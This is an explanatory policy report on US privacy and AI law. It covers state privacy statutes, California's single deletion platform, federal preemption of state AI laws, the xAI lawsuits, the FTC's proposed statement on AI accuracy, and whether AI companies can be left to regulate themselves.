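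Since January 2025, the act has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting it. A deletion request can therefore apply to a trained model as well as to a database. Deleting information from a model is difficult because it is spread across billions of numbers, with no single entry to erase. The developer could retrain the model without the person's data, which is expensive, or adjust the model to remove the data's influence, which is hard to verify. Filtering the model's answers is cheaper but leaves the information in the model.

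The act does not specify which method is enough, and enforcement has not yet settled the question. The companies listed in CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* are data brokers and businesses such as Ford and Tractor Supply, not model developers. Regulators can require more in a settlement, as the FTC did when it made Rite Aid delete images and the algorithms developed from them.

### The Virginia model

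In 2021, Virginia became the second state to pass a general privacy law, and most later states have copied its structure. TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) finds more similarities than differences among the 24 laws. California's law is the main exception.

| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Size test | Any one of the three above | Data on 100,000 residents, or on 25,000 if over half of revenue comes from selling data |
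| Workers and job applicants | Covered | Not covered |
| Sensitive data | A business can use it until the person objects | A business needs consent first |
| Banks and hospitals | Exempt only for data that federal privacy law covers | Exempt as organizations |
| Browser signals that opt people out | Businesses must obey them | No such duty |
| Guaranteed time to fix a violation | None | 30 days |
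| Enforcement | CalPrivacy and the attorney general | The attorney general |

Virginia's law is stricter than California's on sensitive data because it requires consent, and silence does not count as consent. But its exemptions are much wider. Virginia exempts banks entirely, so its law doesn't apply when a bank tracks visitors to its public website for advertising. California's law does apply to those visitors' data, because it exempts only data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which mostly concerns customers.

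In Virginia, the attorney general must warn a company and give it 30 days to fix a violation, known as a cure period, before suing. This spares a small firm from a lawsuit over an honest mistake, but it also lets a company ignore the law until a warning arrives. California ended its guaranteed cure period in 2023, and Colorado and Connecticut have since let theirs expire.

### Profiling and Minnesota's right to question it

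The Virginia model lets people opt out of profiling if a company uses it for decisions about loans, housing, insurance, education, jobs or health care. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's finances, health or behavior, so the right seems well suited to AI.

The exemptions exclude most of these decisions. Virginia exempts banks, hospitals, universities and nonprofits. Job applicants' data is also exempt, as is the use of consumer reports, which landlords rely on to screen tenants. The right still protects someone whose landlord is a large company that scores tenants using its own records. A data broker that sells a risk score can also argue that only its customer makes a decision.

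States have begun to strengthen this part of the model. Connecticut added provisions on significant profiling in 2025, as Andrews, in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation*, reports. Minnesota's law, which took effect on July 31, 2025, goes furthest. If a company profiles someone to make an important decision, that person can:

- question the result and learn why the profiling led to it
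- learn, if feasible, what they could have done to get a different decision, and what they could do in future
- review the data behind it, and have the decision reevaluated if that data was wrong

If a large landlord's software rejects a Minnesotan because it confuses her with a former tenant who owed rent, she can find the error and have the landlord reassess her. But Minnesota's law has many of the same exemptions as Virginia's, including one for job applicants, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the right. So far, little public evidence shows how companies respond to these questions.

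### One broker's profile in three states

A data broker is a company that sells information about people it has no direct relationship with. Its profile of a person might include an address from property records, a list of purchases from a shop, and the broker's own guess that the person is struggling with debt.

| | California | Virginia | A state with no such law |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the profile | Yes, including the guess | Yes, and probably the guess | No general right |
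| Delete the purchases and the guess | Yes, with one request to all registered brokers | The broker can stop using them instead of deleting them | No general right |
| Delete the address | No, it is public | No, it is public | No |
| Stop the sale | Yes | Yes, for sales in exchange for money | No general right |

The Virginian must also know that this broker exists, and Virginia has no register of brokers to check. The third person may still have rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if the broker sells the profile for decisions about credit, jobs or housing, but the act usually doesn't apply if the broker sells it only for marketing. The third person's position is common. Clym's *California DROP Platform* notes that roughly half the states give people no right to have their data deleted.

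### Illinois's biometric law

General privacy laws rarely let people sue, but Illinois's older and narrower Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 does. It requires a company to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), which concerned a theme park that took a boy's fingerprint, the state's supreme court held that people can sue without showing any further harm.

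These lawsuits changed how large companies use AI. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that recognized faces in photos. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, it said it would shut down the system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Facebook cited public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit was probably one cause among several. The link is clearer for Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of online photos. To settle an Illinois case in 2022, it agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide.

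Texas passed a law similar to Illinois's in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it. The first lawsuit came 13 years later, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. Texas won $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement. Public enforcement can be powerful, but Texans had to wait for an attorney general willing to sue.

The Illinois law also shows why businesses fear private lawsuits. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that White Castle, a restaurant chain, violated the law each time a worker scanned a finger. The company estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans. At $5,000 each, the same workers could now claim at most $47.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints.

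Lawyers in California have used a 1967 wiretapping law to sue companies that track website visitors. Legal 500's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026) reports that the state has ended private suits over websites and apps under one part of that law but still allows claims under other parts.

### Penalties and compliance

California's largest CCPA penalties have grown quickly, though most are small for the companies that pay them.

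| Company | Announced | Penalty | Alleged violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors (GM) | May 2026 | $12.75 million | Selling driving data without notice, and keeping it too long |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Sharing website visitors' data with advertisers without an opt-out |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Not applying opt-outs across all of a customer's devices and services |
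| Lyft | October 2026 | $1.8 million | No opt-out within its app |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Ignoring browser opt-out signals |

FedEx's fine is a record for CalPrivacy, but FedEx earns that much revenue in about 20 minutes. The orders that come with the fines may cost companies more than the fines themselves. Hertz, for example, must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and mobile devices, and review any new tracking technology before using it, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

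The GM case matters most for AI. The California Attorney General's *Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s Seat* (2026) alleges that GM collected drivers' locations and habits through OnStar, a service that gives directions and calls for help after a crash. From 2020 to 2024, GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two brokers that wanted to build driver ratings for insurers. GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell such data.

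GM made about $20 million from these sales nationwide. If California's share matched its 12% of the US population, GM earned around $2.4 million there, and the penalty was about five times that. The case was the attorney general's first over data minimization. Akin Gump's *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* advises companies to review what they disclosed to customers before reusing old data for AI.

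GM's sale of driving data did not raise California drivers' insurance premiums. The attorney general said this was probably because the state's insurance law forbids insurers to use driving data to set rates. In this case, a sectoral rule protected drivers better than the general privacy law, under which GM had been selling their data for years.

Independent tests suggest that many companies don't comply. For a 2020 study, Consumer Reports had more than 500 volunteers try to opt out of sales by 214 data brokers. On over 40% of the brokers' websites, at least one of the site's three testers could not find the required link. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, later asked all 543 registered brokers for the data they held, and *Consumer Beware!* (2025) reports that more than 40% never answered. Some that replied demanded personal details they had not previously held, so a request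 could give a broker more data.

Opt-out signals, which a browser sends automatically to each website, avoid this problem, but companies still have to obey them. In another Consumer Reports study, from 2025, researchers turned on the signal, browsed 40 online shops and watched for ads that followed them to other websites. Twelve shops appeared to ignore the signal. This test and the 2020 one came before most of the CCPA penalties in the table, so compliance may have improved since.

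### California's single deletion request

On January 1, 2026, California opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one person's deletion request to every registered data broker. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the platform turns details such as an email address into codes. Since August 1, brokers have had to download these codes, compare them with their own records and delete what matches. They must collect new requests at least every 45 days and then have another 45 to act, so a deletion can take three months. A new law will shorten the 45-day cycle to 30 days. A broker can owe $200 a day for each request it ignores.

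Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP by November 24, averaging over 200 deletions each. That is more than 120 million deletions in under four months, but only about 1.5% of the state's residents had signed up.

Brokers report these deletions themselves. Tobin (2026), in *What the Count Counts*, notes that a broker can truthfully report "Record deleted" while keeping data it collected directly from the person, exempt data, and backup copies it isn't using. A single phone number and a full profile also each count as one deletion. Independent audits of brokers begin in 2028. Before then, CalPrivacy plans to review how brokers handled their first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Journalists at The Markup have also recruited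 users to test whether brokers comply, as described in *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026).

DROP cannot reach brokers that never registered. CalPrivacy has brought 17 enforcement actions against data brokers as part of a sweep for unregistered ones.

### Who has to do the work

Critics of these laws, including the law professor Daniel Solove, argue that individual rights leave the work to the people least able to do it. A person has to learn that a company holds their data, find the right form, prove their identity and repeat this for every company. If each request took ten minutes, writing to the 660 or so brokers on DROP would take 110 hours. Few people would do this, just as few read the notices companies post.

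DROP addresses much of this criticism, since one request takes less than ten minutes. From January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal, so people will no longer need to install a special tool or switch browsers. Privacy rights are far more useful when a person can use them once for every company. But people still have to turn the signal on, and both tools mainly concern selling and sharing data, so neither stops a company from using its own customers' data to profile them.

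Individual rights are even weaker against inference. A model can learn from millions of other shoppers which purchases suggest pregnancy and apply that pattern to someone who deleted all her old data last week. Removing one person's records from the training data would barely change the model. Rules about what companies may infer or sell would protect her better because they apply whether or not she makes a request.

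Maryland has such a rule and also bans the sale of sensitive data, even if the person agrees. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as "a step too far." A ban takes away choices that some people would want, such as trading their location for a discount. Data minimization is a compromise that lets companies use data for the service people asked for and restricts other uses. The GM case is the best evidence that it can work, although the sales had lasted four years and the attorney general began investigating only after a newspaper report.

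### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

In 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to a full House vote than any earlier general privacy bill. A House committee approved it 53 to 2. It would have applied data minimization nationwide and made large companies assess their algorithms. The House speaker, Nancy Pelosi of California, did not bring it to a vote and said it did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their own law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

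Cantwell then negotiated a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. It included a private right of action, which House Republican leaders opposed. In June the sponsors cut its civil rights provisions and its rules on algorithms, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. The committee canceled its vote minutes before the meeting. The bills had lost supporters on one side or the other with each compromise on lawsuits or state laws.

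The main proposal in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, the House Republican bill without a private right of action. It would override the state laws with a single federal one, as My Privacy Blog describes. It had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

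## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

Disagreement over whether to override state laws helped defeat both federal privacy bills, and Congress is now divided over the same question for AI. The Trump administration wants one national policy that overrides the state AI laws it considers burdensome. Many state officials from both parties want to keep their states' laws, at least until Congress passes a law that is as strong.

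### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can explicitly bar state rules in a statute, which is called express preemption. Courts can also infer that a federal law displaces a state law even if the statute doesn't say so.

| Kind of preemption | When state law gives way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Congress writes that states may not regulate something | A 1978 law forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services |
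| Field | Federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state rules | States may not add their own registration rules for foreigners |
| Conflict, by impossibility | Nobody can obey both laws | Makers of generic drugs had to copy the brand's warning label, so state law could not require a stronger warning |
| Conflict, by obstacle | A company can obey both, but the state law frustrates the federal law's purpose | Federal rules let carmakers choose among safety devices, so a buyer could not sue one under state law for leaving out airbags |

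The Constitution also limits state laws where Congress has not acted, under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, and a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine cautiously in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small enclosures, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

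Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law that could forbid state rules or occupy the field. Opponents of state AI laws therefore have to show a conflict with an older federal statute, prove an excessive burden on interstate commerce, or rely on another part of the Constitution, such as the First Amendment.

### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Senators changed this moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband money, but neither version included federal rules to replace the state laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

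President Trump pursued the same goal in an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot do what the moratorium would have done, because the supremacy clause gives precedence to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to a president's instructions to federal agencies. Taft's *Executive Order 14365* notes that the order did not overturn any state AI law.

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) instead directs officials to use their existing powers. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful, but only a judge can strike the law down.

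The order also uses federal funding to put pressure on states. It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026. States with laws on the list would lose access to broadband funds that are not for building networks. Other agencies would consider whether to give discretionary grants only to states that have no such law, or that agree not to enforce it while they receive the money.

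Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add these conditions only if the statute authorizing the grant allows it. The Supreme Court also requires conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. State rules on hiring software have no obvious connection to broadband. The White House seems to have anticipated this objection, because the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens the broadband program.

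Finally, the order gives tasks to two independent agencies. The FTC had to explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. A regulation can preempt state law only within the authority that Congress gave the agency. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to override all state net neutrality laws because the agency lacked that authority. The FCC might also lack the authority to override state laws on AI models.

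The FCC's 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, and the broadband condition depends on the list too. By late May 2026, the list was more than two months overdue.

### xAI's lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI act. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), xAI argues that the act violates the First Amendment, the dormant commerce clause, and the rights to due process and equal protection. It does not claim that federal law preempts the act.

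The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation. The department argues that Colorado's act violates equal protection because companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race or sex, and because the act exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggest in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the intervention could signal an effort to preempt state AI laws through litigation. But a victory on equal protection grounds would remove only Colorado's law and would not create a national rule.

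The court has not ruled on any of these arguments. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, an April 27 order requested by all the parties gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of Colorado's rules to ask for an injunction. If Weiser's adoption of the rules on November 19 counts as final, the deadline is December 17.

In the meantime, Colorado may not investigate or sue over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order covers whatever law replaced the 2024 act, and its wording is not limited to xAI. Colorado's new law applies from January 1, 2027, but a company that ignores it in the first weeks will probably face no penalty from the state. xAI may have to rewrite its complaint because the legislature has repealed the duty of care that the lawsuit attacked.

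xAI sued Minnesota on July 27 over a ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported xAI in this case too, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day.

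### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, more than three months after the order's deadline. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes AI companies have led people to expect answers that pursue the user's goals as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. Under the proposal, ordinary model errors don't count as deception, though lying about how often they happen might.

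The FTC adds that a state law does not excuse a company's hidden steering. It also suggests that Section 5 implicitly preempts state laws that require such deception. Its main example is Colorado's revised law, which can make developers liable when customers use their systems to discriminate.

A developer might find that its hiring model ranks women lower than men and adjust the model to avoid liability in Colorado. Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived an employer that expected the most accurate ranking. But a model trained on past hires predicts whom managers would have chosen, not who would do the job well. The adjustment could therefore make the ranking more or less accurate, and the developer would have to compare the ranking with workers' later performance to find out.

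Even if the adjustment makes the ranking less accurate, the developer can tell its customers about it. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies can avoid deception by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that their systems put certain objectives ahead of what users request. A developer that does so can obey both laws, so the argument that compliance with both is impossible fails.

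The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency might say the law pushes developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. ICLE, a think tank, considers this obstacle argument even weaker than the argument that companies cannot obey both laws, and it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey the FTC Act. Because ICLE favors uniform federal AI policy, its doubts carry more weight than similar objections from EPIC (2026), which supports the state laws and wants the FTC to abandon the statement. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects on First Amendment grounds that the FTC would decide which AI answers are accurate enough.

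The FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to request comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized it since. A final version would be guidance, so the FTC could use it to warn companies when it might sue them, but the statement could not itself override a state law. A court would decide whether federal law overrides the state law, and since *Loper Bright* it would not have to defer to the FTC.

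### The Great American AI Act and the midterm elections

On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how companies use the models.

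Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would replace some of the state laws it removed with federal duties. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements. Trahan's office said that these standards would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. California would also lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

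Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions would mostly survive because they concern use. The boundary between use and development is not always clear. Colorado makes developers tell their customers what kinds of data they used to train a system. A developer could call this a rule about development, while Colorado could reply that it concerns the sale of a finished product.

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. A moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them was already unpopular in both parties and now looks even less likely. Trahan's later bill, like the other two main proposals on frontier AI, would leave stronger state laws in place. The elections do not affect the executive order or the task force, and Trump can still veto bills. In Colorado, Weiser has reached the two-term limit, so a new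 attorney general will take over the xAI case in January.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule most often mention the cost of complying with many state laws. A company that screens job applicants in ten states has to keep track of ten legislatures, and the legal fees are a heavier burden for a firm of 20 people than for Google. Some states reduce this problem by exempting most small firms, as California does in its rules on automated decisions, but Colorado does not.

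The total cost of differing state AI laws is very uncertain, and the best-known estimate is for privacy laws. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that state privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from large technology companies. The estimate assumed that all 50 states would pass a privacy law. It also included what a Texas company, for example, would spend to obey California's law, much of which the company would still spend under a federal law with the same duties.

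Public agencies have no such donors, but their estimates also depend heavily on assumptions. In 2019, consultants for California's attorney general put the initial cost of the CCPA at up to $55 billion. They assumed that three-quarters of the state's businesses would have to comply, at $50,000 to $2 million each depending on size. That share was probably too high, since the act exempts most small businesses.

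Staff at the state's privacy agency later estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. After the agency narrowed the draft, the first-year estimate fell 83%, to $143 million, even though the number of states with such rules had not changed. A broad national law could therefore cost businesses more than several narrow state ones.

None of these estimates isolates the extra cost of having many laws instead of one. Suppose a company spends $100,000 complying with its first state AI law: $80,000 on listing its systems, testing them and training staff, and $20,000 on that state's forms and legal advice. If nine more states pass similar laws, each adds $20,000, for a total of $280,000. One federal law with the same duties would cost $100,000, so the ten state laws cost an extra $180,000. Multiplying the first state's cost by ten would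 put the extra cost at $900,000, five times too high.

If one law required what another forbade in the same situation, that would be a better reason for a national rule than cost, because no amount of spending could resolve the conflict. The main state and city laws on hiring software don't seem to conflict in this way. An employer can publish the audit that New York City requires, notify workers in Illinois, give Californians a detailed notice in advance, and send Coloradans a disclosure after a rejection. The different definitions and deadlines make this tedious, but the employer can sort applicants by state or follow the strictest rule for everyone.

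Testing for bias comes closest to a conflict. A company needs data on traits such as race to compare groups, and many privacy laws restrict the collection of sensitive data. Virginia's law, for example, requires consent, but a company can ask for it, and the law does not cover job applicants.

State laws could still conflict directly. If one state required developers to reduce racial disparities in a model's answers and another banned them from adjusting those answers, a developer might need two versions of its model. Congress could resolve this by overriding only the conflicting rules.

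Supporters of a national rule also object to one large state governing the whole country. This objection is most convincing for rules on developing models. A developer normally trains one model for all its customers, so a Californian rule on training also affects Texans, who cannot vote in California's elections. But an employer can follow Colorado's rules for Coloradans alone. The Great American AI Act's division between development and use is therefore fairly sensible. However, Texans would gain a say over how models are trained only if Congress passed its own rules rather than just removing California's.

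The argument about competition with China is the hardest to test. American companies kept their lead while states were passing about 150 AI-related laws a year, although they might have moved faster without those laws. Many of these laws cover matters such as hiring, chatbots and fake images, and do little to slow the training of a new model. China also regulates AI, and requires many companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. A Chinese company that sells hiring software in Colorado also has to obey Colorado's law.

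### The case for keeping state laws

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis described a state as a laboratory that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. States have treated some of their technology laws as experiments and revised them. Utah narrowed its chatbot rules after a year, and Illinois limited damages under its biometric law. Colorado replaced its original AI act before that act took effect. If Congress had passed the original act as federal law, companies across the country would have had to wait for Congress to fix it.

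State and local laws are useful as experiments only if someone measures the results. Researchers and state auditors examined New York City's hiring law, and their work produced good evidence. Colorado's first act produced none because it never applied to anyone. Most of the 24 state privacy laws also copy the structure of Virginia's, so states have tried far fewer than 24 approaches.

Opponents of preemption also fear that Congress will remove state rules and put little in their place. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Great American AI Act would set a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. The worry is serious because Congress has spent years failing to pass a privacy law.

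Mortgage lending provides some evidence. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending, without imposing equally strict federal rules. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that national banks then made more loans with risky terms in the states that had such laws. Some competitors still bound by state law also took more risks, in ways that the law allowed. After the housing crash, Congress made it harder for the regulator to override state consumer laws.

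The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would reduce this danger, because states could enforce their laws again unless Congress extended the preemption. But AI could change a lot in three years, and state agencies might lose their expert staff in the meantime.

Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it did with employment discrimination in Title VII and medical privacy in HIPAA. This would protect people in states with no AI law without weakening protection anywhere else. But companies would get less uniformity than they want, since they would have to follow both the federal standard and any stronger state one. Hospitals have worked this way for more than 20 years, so it is manageable, at least for organizations with compliance staff.

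The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter car emissions limits than the federal ones, with federal permission. Other states can adopt either set, so carmakers face at most two. A similar compromise for AI would keep most of the benefits of uniformity and allow one state to experiment. But it would give California even more of the influence that supporters of a national rule complain about, and it would depend on continued federal permission. In 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's permissions on emissions, and the state sued.

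## The case for and against self-regulation by AI companies

Whether Congress or the states make the rules for AI, they must decide how much to leave to the companies that build it. The White House advised Congress in its March 2026 framework to rely on "industry-led standards", and most of what it has since asked of frontier developers is formally voluntary. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. The term covers both a policy that one company publishes on its website and an organization that can bar stockbrokers from the industry.

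### Who can change the rules

| Kind | Example | Who can change the rules | What a company risks by breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own policy | A developer's promise to pause if a model becomes too dangerous | The company, whenever it likes | Bad publicity, or a lawsuit if it misled customers |
| Industry code | Responsible Care, a program for chemical makers | The member companies | Pressure from other members, or at worst expulsion |
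| Promise to government | The 2023 White House commitments on AI | The company can stop complying, and the government can ask for something new | The government's displeasure |
| Self-regulatory body under public supervision | FINRA, for stockbrokers | The body, usually with a federal agency's approval | Fines, suspension or the loss of its business |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit funded by fees from brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, examines them and can fine them. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably may not expel a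 firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. To create a similar body for AI, Congress would have to name an agency to supervise it.

FINRA's examiners, like the SEC's, failed for years to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud through a firm that belonged to FINRA. But FINRA has powers that no AI organization has. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers that publishes technical reports on safety. Membership is voluntary, and the Forum does not fine its members.

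### The argument for deference

The case for leaving AI safety largely to the companies rests on four claims:

1. Companies know their own systems best.
2. Concern for their reputation, fear of lawsuits and the threat of legislation make them act on that knowledge.
3. Statutes would go out of date or slow useful work.
4. If a company breaks its promises, people will notice and the company will suffer for it.

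Companies' expertise is not enough to justify self-regulation. A company that knows about a flaw may still earn more by ignoring it, and concern for its reputation gives it little reason to keep a promise if outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The claim that companies know more than regulators is the easiest to defend. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, found no meaningful federal rules on cementing a deepwater well or testing the cement, although this work was among the most critical on the rig. The commission doubted that regulators would ever match the industry's expertise, partly because companies pay much better. Frontier AI developers also pay far more than the government does.

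AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, but that may not be enough for them to regulate themselves well. Developers cannot fully trace how their models reach an answer, and they did not foresee some of what their agents did in 2026. Officials who rely on a company's expertise also depend on its honesty. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that two of its pilots had deceived federal regulators about software on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes had crashed, killing 346 people.

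Fear of lawsuits is a weaker motive for preventing harm when the damage could exceed what a company is able to pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the danger would save the public more than it cost, but the company's owners would lose money by paying for it.

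*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn warns that this might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Strict liability also would not solve the problem in the example, because the company would still have only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer would charge more to cover a dangerous model before any accident happened.

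### Online privacy, 1998 to 2000

The federal government has tried self-regulation with a new technology before. In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites and found that only 14% of a sample of 674 commercial sites gave any notice of how they collected personal information. The next year, the FTC still called self-regulation "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of ensuring fair practices, because the internet was changing so quickly, and people now make much the same argument about AI.

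The FTC looked for four things on websites: notice of what a site did with personal data, a choice about it, access to the data, and security. Only 10% of sites in a 1999 survey had disclosures that touched on all four, but most commissioners wanted to give companies more time (FTC, 2000). In May 2000 the FTC reported that 20% of the busiest commercial sites implemented all four, and it asked Congress for a law (FTC, 2000). Two commissioners dissented and pointed to the recent improvement, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*.

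The dissenters had a point, since the share of sites covering all four principles had roughly doubled in a year, although the surveys used slightly different tests. But the FTC had spent those years warning companies that it might ask for a law. The improvement is therefore evidence that the threat of legislation works, but little evidence of what companies do without that threat.

The surveys also measured what companies posted, not what they did with people's data. Thomas Leary, an FTC commissioner, warned in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that merely mentioning privacy on a site could make people think they were well protected. Congress never passed the general law that the FTC wanted, and the first state law of this kind took effect 20 years later. Privacy policies were normal by then, but General Motors sold drivers' data despite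 having one.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Chemical companies wrote a much more detailed code. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code with more than 100 management practices, and required its roughly 180 member companies to follow it.

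Members chose their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, and no outsider had to check it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies from 1990 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and products and each chemical's toxicity. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in one analysis more slowly. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a company for ignoring the code.

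Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can hide poor performers by making them look like everyone else. They found that non-members improved faster after the program began, and one of their explanations is that the program drew public attention to companies outside it.

The program's effect is hard to separate from differences between companies that join and those that don't, though later researchers tried to separate them better. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. The estimate depends on the method. In an earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the same economists found no average effect on pollution per worker,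 and increases of 7% to 9% in only some tests. Neither version shows that the program reduced members' pollution.

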